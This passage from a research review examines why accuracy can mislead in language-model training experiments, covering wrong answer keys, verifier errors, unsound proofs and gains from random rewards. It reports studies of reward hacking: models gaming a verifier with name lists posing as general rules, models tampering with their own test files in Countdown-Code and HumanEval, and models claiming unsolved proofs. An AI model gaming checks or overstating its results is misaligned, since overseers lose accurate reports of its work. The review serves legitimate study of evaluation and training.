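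Harder benchmarks have far more errors. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of them as published, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

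In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues recruited physicists to audit six benchmarks. On the three that draw on public exercises and examinations, they examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The model was at fault in only four. In the rest, the question was faulty, the reference answer was wrong or the grader rejected a correct response. On the physics part of HLE, the model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction, but the first figure covers all 202 original questions and the second covers only the 116 that remained after the audit.

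These audits overstate the problem of wrong keys for most alignment experiments, which use weaker models on easier questions. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time is then marked wrong on 4.75% of questions because of the key and on another 4.75% because of its own mistakes, so half the answers marked wrong are correct. For a model that is right half the time, only one in twenty of the answers marked wrong is correct.

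### Guessing and clues in the options

A model that can answer 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. If it learns to answer another 10% of the questions, its score rises by only 7.5 percentage points, to 62.5%. Subtracting 0.25 from the score and dividing by 0.75 gives the share of questions it can answer without guessing, but only if it guesses evenly among the options. Land and Bikel let the chance of a correct guess vary from question to question, because a tempting wrong option can push it below 25%.

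Guessing also improves coverage on multiple-choice questions. A policy that guesses among four options picks the right letter in about a quarter of its samples, so ten samples include the right letter about 94% of the time. Best-of-N can then return a correct answer that no sample reached by reasoning. On a MATH problem beyond its ability, the same policy would almost never produce the right answer, so no selection method could help.

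Multiple-choice options alone can reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
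| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra options. Wrong options written by a language model seem to differ from correct ones in ways that another model can learn. In the original TruthfulQA, choosing the odd one out was often enough to get the right answer.

These results prove that the clues exist, but they don't show whether models use them when they can also read the question. Without the special training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. The clues are therefore a modest concern when accuracy is used only for evaluation, since nothing trains the tested policy to find them. Training on multiple-choice accuracy does reward the policy for finding them, much as Chandak and colleagues did deliberately.

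### Answer extraction and verifiers

Free-form questions have no answer options, but their answers are harder to extract and to compare with the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the verifiers that do this and the errors they make. It reports that the choice of extraction method alone can change a MATH score by up to 10 points. It also cites an audit by Xin (2026), who rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms. Widely used checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, depending on its settings.

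Verifiers that follow fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. A rule may fail to match equivalent answers, such as 180 minutes and 3 hours, or 0.5π and 90°. The verifiers rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, partly because those models solve problems with more complicated answers. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the response or the reference answer as the main cause of wrong rejections.

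A language model used as a verifier can recognise more forms of an answer than a rule-based verifier, but it may also accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 by Cai and colleagues (2025), in which a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By contrast, El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, also a learned verifier, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, which they had made artificially, but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

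### What these errors do to a comparison

Let p be the true share of correct responses, t the chance that the grader accepts a correct response, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The correct responses add tp to the score and the wrong ones add f(1 − p), so

observed score = f + (t − f)p.

If grading marks 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.1) as correct, a true accuracy of 0.50 still appears as 0.50, because the two kinds of error cancel. A true accuracy of 0.55 appears as 0.54. The difference shrinks from five points to four, and detecting it takes about 56% more questions, since the number required grows with 1/(t − f)².

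For guessing among four options, t = 1 and f = 0.25. The formula also covers wrong keys. If every flawed MMLU question simply had the wrong letter as its key, and wrong responses were spread evenly over the other options, t would be 0.935 and f about 0.022, so a five-point gain would appear as 4.6 points.

The table applies the formula to the verifiers above, for a policy that is right half the time.

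| Verifier | t | f | Observed score | Apparent size of a five-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.896 | 0 | 44.8% | 4.5 points |
| Language model | 0.838 | 0.336 | 58.7% | 2.5 points |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.608 | 0.020 | 31.4% | 2.9 points |

The same policy could score anywhere from 31% to 59% depending on the verifier, so accuracies from different verifiers are not comparable. Apart from sampling error, each verifier would still rank a better policy above a worse one if t is greater than f and neither differs between the two policies.

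The order of two methods can change when t or f depends on how a response is written. Suppose method A is right 55% of the time but often writes its answers in words, so a rule-based verifier accepts only 80% of its correct answers. Method B is right 50% of the time but writes plain numbers, so the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers. Method A scores 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 and method B scores 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475, so the less accurate method gets the higher score.

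The rule-based grader for PHYBench, one of the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. Afterwards they scored 89.9% and 90.2%, a difference of one response in 348. The audit also removed 13 of the 100 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 13, but removing them could account for at most 13 points of the original 20-point gap. The rest must have come from the grading or from chance differences between runs.

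An error of this type could look like overoptimisation. As N grows, best-of-N selects more responses in the style that the reward model scores highly. If that style puts more words into the final answer, a rule-based verifier will reject more correct answers at high N, and accuracy will seem to fall even if the selected answers are correct just as often. This is less likely on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers, than on MATH. Grading a sample of responses by hand at low and high N would detect it.

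Errors can also depend on question difficulty. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. With that verifier, a method that improved mainly on hard problems would get credit for about half of its improvement.

### Verifier errors during training

In RLVR the verifier's verdict is the reward, so its errors affect what the policy learns. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors, meaning errors that depend only on whether the response is correct. A correct response then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation σ, which leaves an advantage of (t − f)/σ for correct responses. In their simplified model, accuracy a changes at the rate

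da/dt = η × (J/σ) × a²(1 − a)²,

where the t in da/dt is time, η is the learning rate and J = t − f, with t again the acceptance rate. Accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards zero if J is negative. At J = 0 the model predicts no systematic change, although random rewards have raised accuracy in some experiments. With acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1, learning at 50% accuracy proceeds at 80% of its normal speed.

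Rejecting correct answers does extra harm late in training. The remaining error rate eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if the verifier never makes this mistake, but only as the inverse of training time if it makes it at any constant rate. When nearly every response is correct, a reliable verifier gives nearly identical rewards, so their standard deviation σ is tiny, and GRPO magnifies the few remaining differences by dividing by σ. Wrong rejections keep σ large, which weakens this effect.

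The theory covers unlimited training, but actual training runs are finite. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems for two passes through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, lowering J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% using correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

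Systematic errors can have quite different effects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing a common formatting symbol, the policy stopped using the symbol and reached nearly the same final accuracy as with clean rewards. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that the policy could learn to produce, training stalled or collapsed, sometimes even though the verifier very rarely accepted such answers at the start.

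A policy can't always avoid wrong rejections by changing the format of its answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based verifier alone, and then with a small language model that reviewed every answer the rules had rejected. Adding the language model raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%. Longer training did not close the gap, probably because when the rules reject every correct answer to a question, all responses get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that question.

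Wrong keys can also do lasting damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over five mathematics benchmarks, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. Checking the keys again was the only repair that worked. A correction based on known error rates failed because it relies on the errors being unrelated to the question.

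Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the trained policies exceed 32 billion parameters. Qwen and Llama differ under random errors, so the tolerance may not be general.

Experimenters can fix errors much more easily when they use accuracy only to measure results. They can regrade the stored responses with a better key or verifier, or they can check a sample by hand to estimate t and f for each method, then solve the formula for p. If accuracy was also the training reward, better grading improves the measurement but doesn't change the policy, so experimenters must train again to remove the effect of the errors.

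Training also changes t and f. Suppose a policy's accuracy stays at 50%, but it learns to write answers in a form the rules accept, so t rises from 0.80 to 0.95. With f = 0, its score rises from 40% to 47.5%. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting the grader used for evaluation separately from the training verifier.

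The best verifier for training may not be the best one for evaluation. In evaluation, if error rates are constant, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances shrink a measured difference in accuracy equally. In training, wrong acceptances are more dangerous because the policy may learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A strict rule-based verifier can therefore be a reasonable choice for training but a poor one for evaluation, where it gives too little credit to correct answers in unusual forms.

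### Matching free-form answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The tested model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, also given the question, then checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than judging without a reference, because the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

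They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders each accept 70% of responses, they will agree on 58% by chance, so agreement on 90% gives π = (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.76. The next table compares ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, with a rule-based checker of free-form answers as the standard.

| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
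| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Multiple choice agreed poorly mainly because the model often picked the right option for problems it could not solve unaided. Such cases made up 85% of the disagreements.

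Two of the researchers graded four leading models' responses to questions with answers in words. They kept only questions that both thought had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. Recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters came close. Agreement with the human graders was lower for model judges that didn't have the reference answer, and lower still for multiple choice.

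Besides affecting agreement, the change of format lowered scores on the GPQA Diamond questions by more than 20% across the models, to 60% for the best. The ranking of some models also changed. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

The human graders also worked from the reference answers, so their agreement with the matching models does not show that the keys were right. Answer matching needs questions with a single correct answer. This requirement excluded more than half of the questions and left a larger proportion from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues do not recommend the method for translation, summaries, proofs or code.

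They also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. This matters much more when accuracy is used for training than when it is only used for measurement. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that a verifier trained specifically for grading gave worse RLVR results than its counterpart without that training, even though it graded a fixed set of answers more accurately.

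## Correct answers without sound reasoning

The third premise, that a correct final answer reflects sound reasoning, can fail in two ways. A model may try to solve the problem, make a mistake and still reach the right answer, as response D did when it added the four and the two in the problem about Beth's cookies. Or it may produce something that passes the check without solving the task at all. Both can happen even when the key is right and the answer is read correctly, so better keys and better answer extraction do not help.

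### Proof scores and answer scores

By early 2025, the leading models did about as well as top human competitors in math contests that require only a numerical answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. Eleven models attempted each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times, and two expert judges marked every solution out of 7. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best average total, 12.6 out of 42. Seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less, although they almost always claimed to have solved the problems.

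Some of the mistakes seemed to come from training on final answers. Models checked a pattern in a few small cases and then treated it as proved, which is often enough to find a numerical answer. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied one problem's conditions, then put only the number 2 in the answer box.

USAMO problems are harder than those in the numerical contests, so the USAMO scores do not measure how often correct answers rest on bad reasoning. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) comp

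ares final-answer accuracy with proof correctness on the same 112 contest problems. Human judges checked the proofs in solutions whose final answers were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

Part of Gemini's loss may be grading error. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. At that rate, judges would reject about one valid proof in twenty, too few to explain o3's result. However, the judges marked what each model wrote, so a sound idea with a missing step could fail along with a bad one.

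The same project tested best-of-N using human-checked proofs. For each problem, o4-mini wrote eight proofs and then chose among them. Without selection, 26% of the proofs were correct. Judging each proof separately raised this to 36%, and comparing proofs in pairs raised it to 47%. Selection can therefore improve reasoning as well as answers, although eight samples are far too few to test for the falls in accuracy that Huang and colleagues found at larger N.

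### Where models stand in 2026

Language models' scores on proofs rose quickly. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that on the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, compared with 30% for the best model a year earlier. Three language models graded the 2026 proofs, and model graders had been far too generous in 2025. One of the 2025 graders, o3-mini, gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9. But no grader in the 2025 study gave any model more than 24 of the 42 points, so lenient marking alone is unlikely to explain a score of 95%. Model graders have also improved. On the proofs in the 2025 corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, nearly as often as two people agreed with each other.

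MathArena, the platform that ran the USAMO tests, has since retired its competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes three replacements based on recent research papers. ArXivMath requires a final answer, and ArXivLean requires a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. BrokenArXiv gives the model a false statement to prove. A response earns full points if it identifies the statement as false and no points if it claims to prove it. A model that always declined to answer would score 66.7%.

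| Model | Final answers, October 2026 | False claims, October 2026 | Lean proofs, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon did slightly better than Opus 5.5 on final answers but much worse on false claims, where even Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it. An experimenter who knew only the final-answer scores would have misranked the trustworthiness of the three models' proofs. The low Lean scores are harder to interpret, because the problems are different and writing Lean is a separate skill.

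The strongest models now rarely claim to have a proof when they don't. Of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the false claims in the August edition, 77 identified the claim as false and the other 91 stated that the model could not find a proof. The model also presented all 13 of its wrong final answers on ArXivMath as guesses. A grader that checks only the final answer does not account for this warning and gives full marks to correct guesses.

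Even experts find it hard to decide whether a research-level proof is sound. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one false step can invalidate an argument even when every later step follows from it. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test for which paid experts spent two days at Harvard reviewing proofs by AI models. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, as a journal would, and some proofs were borderline.

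### Counting only solutions with correct reasoning

Researchers often report pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K responses has the right answer. When K is large, this measure rewards guessing. Answers in AIME, an American math contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A policy that made 1,024 random guesses per question would get the right answer at least once on 64% of questions.

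Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts a question as solved only if at least one of K responses has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. They found that RLVR raised this measure for every K up to 1,024. The improvement began early in training and carried over to new questions.

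Rewarding only correct answers can also improve reasoning. Suppose half of a policy's responses use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and are right 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6. Sound responses average 0.3 above that and unsound ones 0.3 below, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. The effect disappears if the policy has an unsound method that is right just as often as sound reasoning, and reverses if the unsound method is right more often.

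CoT-Pass@K needs a judge for the reasoning, and in practice the judge has to be a model because nobody can read a thousand solutions to every question. The judge's mistakes matter more as K grows. If a judge accepts 10% of flawed solutions, and ten responses to a question reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, there is a 65% chance that the judge accepts at least one of them. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore more convincing for small K than for K = 1,024.

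Estimates of how often right answers have wrong reasoning vary with the task and the model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than the reasoning behind them. Earlier work reported that this gap grew with model size, but the 2026 paper found that it was smaller for the best and largest models.

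One reason for the gap is that models can produce an answer without working it out. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that jump to the correct answer from reasoning that does not lead there. The researchers had a model give only a final answer and checked its top 64 candidates. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems where the model's solution had contained such a jump, compared with 63% of problems where the solution was flawed in another way but still reached the correct answer. This suggests that the model often had the answer available before it wrote the solution. With 64 candidates, though, some matches will be luck, especially when a problem has few plausible answers.

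### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A model may also give a valid argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this with two scores in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

For the first score, causal importance, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each token and make the model answer at once. If the final answer is already as likely after a few words as after the full reasoning, the score is near zero. For the second score, sufficiency, they delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning is sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

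Training Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of reasoning problem improved accuracy, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to reason. Where both scores ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

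These findings are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, who tested whether the written reasoning was correct, not whether the model used it. The tasks also differed, and a 3-billion-parameter model may find different shortcuts from a large one. The problem seems fixable, since fine-tuning on a small set of good solutions before RLVR raised both scores. Adding the scores to the reward also raised them, with the same accuracy as ordinary RLVR.

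### Lists of examples in place of a rule

Unlike in the earlier cases, some models in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did not give the kind of answer the question asked for. Each task describes several trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

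Because a correct rule can take many forms, the usual verifier applies the rule to the trains in the task and checks that it labels them correctly, instead of comparing it with a reference answer. A list that names each eastbound train also passes this check, although it is useless for any other train. Some models gave such lists openly, and others worked the names into a statement that looked like a general rule.

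To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, leave properties such as colour unchanged, and run the same output through the verifier again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

The next table combines their results with those on their public *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. The last column is the sum of the two before it, which is the accuracy the ordinary verifier would have reported.

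| Model | General rules | Shortcuts | Passed the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini (high effort) | 79.5% | 8.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano (medium effort) | 47.0% | 36.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 82.2% |
| o3-mini | 62.2% | 14.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 66.0% | 0% | 66.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 38.5% | 1.3% | 39.8% |

GPT-5 Nano found far fewer general rules than GPT-5, even though it scored slightly higher on the ordinary check. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 Nano found a general rule 3% of the time and gave a shortcut 74% of the time.

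Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because models they believe were trained without it, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced none. They had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models. RLVR is not sufficient to cause shortcuts, since two OLMo-3 models trained with it also produced none. GPT-5 Nano produced about three quarters of the shortcuts in the paper, and most of the additional models on the leaderboard are at or near zero.

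The evidence that more reasoning effort leads to more shortcuts is also mixed. GPT-5 Mini went from 0 shortcuts at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. But the counts for GPT-5 Nano (70, 368 and 325) and the open model GPT-OSS 120B (4, 57 and 11) peaked at medium effort.

A training experiment supports the causal claim more directly. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and the other with a verifier that renamed the objects first. With the ordinary verifier, the ordinary reward and the reward after renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the reward after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run per verifier on one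 type of task, but it shows that training with a verifier that fails to detect the shortcut can be enough for a model to learn it.

Shortcuts can also distort experiments that use accuracy only to measure performance, because the policy may have learned them in earlier training and still use them on the benchmark. An experimenter who compares policies with different training histories therefore has to check for shortcuts even if neither policy has had access to the answer key. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes catching the problem earlier by testing the verifier for wrong acceptances before training begins.

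### What renamed and altered questions add

Renaming separates general rules from shortcuts, which plain accuracy counts together. It also doesn't require access to the model's hidden reasoning. The verifier checks the same output twice, so sampling randomness can't cause a difference between the two results.

However, renaming finds only shortcuts that depend on names. Suppose the intended rule concerns red cars, but every eastbound train in the task also has a long car. A rule about long cars would pass both checks. Finding that mistake requires new trains on which the two rules give different labels.

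On most mathematics benchmarks, the output is a number with nothing in it to rename, so the experimenter has to alter the question. If Beth bakes six batches instead of four, the correct answer is 9 cookies for each of the 16 people. The method in response D gives 8, which shows that the method is wrong.

Altered questions need new responses, so some results will differ between versions by chance. If a policy is right 80% of the time on each version, independently, it will get the original right and the altered one wrong on 16% of questions without using any shortcut, and it will do the reverse equally often. The useful figure is therefore the difference in overall accuracy between the two sets, but a drop could still mean that the new numbers make the arithmetic harder, or that the model had memorised the original questions.

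### Recording true success and passed tests separately

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where both the proxy reward and the true reward are exact. The model has to combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can change both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the model's expression solves the original problem, and training never uses this reward. A response counts as reward hacking if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

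Of eight models trained with RLVR on the proxy reward, six got better at the arithmetic and two learned to tamper with the files instead. One of those two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up hacking in about 60% of its responses.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the models on solutions by o4-mini before RLVR, as developers often do with a stronger model's output. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, of which about 1.2%, fewer than 200, had passed by tampering. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at first, but some quickly learned to during RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack without the fine-tuning, reached a hacking rate of 96.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

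When the researchers removed the tampered solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. Filtering by the proxy reward could not have removed these solutions, because they had all passed the test.

The behavior spread to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding tasks, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% before fine-tuning to 38% after RLVR. These percentages are approximate because a language model identified the exploits, and its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was between 0.60 and 0.81 across two benchmarks.

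### When a correct answer is enough

Countdown-Code lets the model edit its own test, but a mathematics benchmark does not. Khalifa and colleagues argue that in mathematics, matching the answer key is nearly the same as meeting the true objective and leaves no loophole to exploit. This is reasonable if the objective is a correct answer, but o3's proofs are a clear counterexample if the objective is a sound solution.

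For some alignment questions, checking whether the answer is correct is enough. Huang and colleagues' conclusions about overoptimisation still hold, because under their definition of true reward a correct response counts equally whether it came from luck or careful reasoning. Checking the answer is also enough when a person needs only a number and the benchmark questions resemble the ones that person will ask. Accuracy then estimates how often the number will be right, whatever process produced it.

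Accuracy is not enough if people plan to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues show that accuracy can rise while the reasoning becomes less informative. Accuracy is also not enough for claims about new situations, where a list of labelled trains doesn't help, or for tasks such as proofs and explanations, where the reasoning is the product. It can also hide improvements in a reward model. A reward model that learns to prefer response A to response D has become better at recognising sound work, but its best-of-N accuracy on that question stays the same.

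When a model can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, an experimenter can keep accuracy as the main measure and have people check the reasoning in a sample of the correct responses. If 8% of one method's correct answers and 30% of another's rest on flawed reasoning, 100 correct responses from each method are enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 5% and 8% would take more than 500 from each.

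## Accuracy gains that the reward did not cause

The fourth premise is that the reward under test caused the gain in accuracy. This is easy to check with best-of-N, because a reward model that gives random scores selects a random response, which leaves accuracy at the base policy's level. Any reliable gain above that level must come from information in the scores. Training, however, changes the policy itself, so accuracy can rise even when the reward contains no information about which answers are correct.

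### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO for 300 steps. Across runs, they changed only the rule that gave each response a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| A response earns a reward of 1 if | Change in MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
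| Its answer is correct | +29.1 points |
| Its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 points |
| Its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 points |
| It contains a marked answer box with something in it | +13.8 points |

Rewarding half of the responses at random produced almost three quarters of the accuracy gain from correct rewards. Randomly rewarding 0.1%, 30% or 70% of responses gave similar results.

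Many of the randomly rewarded answers happened to be correct, but that does not explain the accuracy gain. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so when a coin toss decides the reward, it penalises correct responses as often as it favours them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Because random rewards never depend on the answer key, training would produce the same policies with the same probabilities even if every answer in the key were wrong. The key therefore cannot have caused the gain, provided that the experimenter doesn't use it to decide when to stop training or which run to report.

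If the effects are additive, knowing the correct answers contributed 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points (standard error about 2.7), or about a quarter of the gain. This is only a rough estimate, because the two rewards changed the model's behaviour in different ways.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random rewards left Llama models unchanged or made them worse. An experimenter who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily attribute a gain to it that random rewards would also have produced. Shao and colleagues point out that many recent RLVR studies draw their conclusions mainly or only from Qwen models.

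### Memorised questions

One explanation is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B correctly continued with a question about 2²⁴. On the newly released LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions.

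A model could hardly guess 2²⁴ from those words, so the contamination of MATH-500 is well established. It is harder to prove that contamination caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues tested this by generating 5-step and 10-step arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them, giving partial credit for answers close to the right number. Correct rewards improved performance steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded as the expressions got longer. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

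The annual AIME contests show a similar pattern. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, and the model could complete six of the 30 questions when given the first 60% of each question's text. It could complete none of the AIME 2025 questions, and rewards other than the correct one changed its accuracy on them by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

However, random arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being newly generated. A long calculation leaves little choice of method, so these problems would also hide any gain from choosing a better one. The failure of random rewards on them is consistent with contamination but doesn't rule out this other explanation.

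In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced memorisation in the trained network to layers 18 to 20, which seemed to trigger the recall of stored answers. When they restored the original weights in part of those layers, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked but did not change on LiveMathBench questions.

They also built a detector for prompts that seemed to trigger recall, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it fired. The detector fired on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got right only after training, and weakening the neurons made 19 of those answers wrong again. It fired on none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. This is causal evidence that part of the gain depended on recall. But 109 of the 128 answers stayed right, perhaps because the intervention only weakened the neurons.

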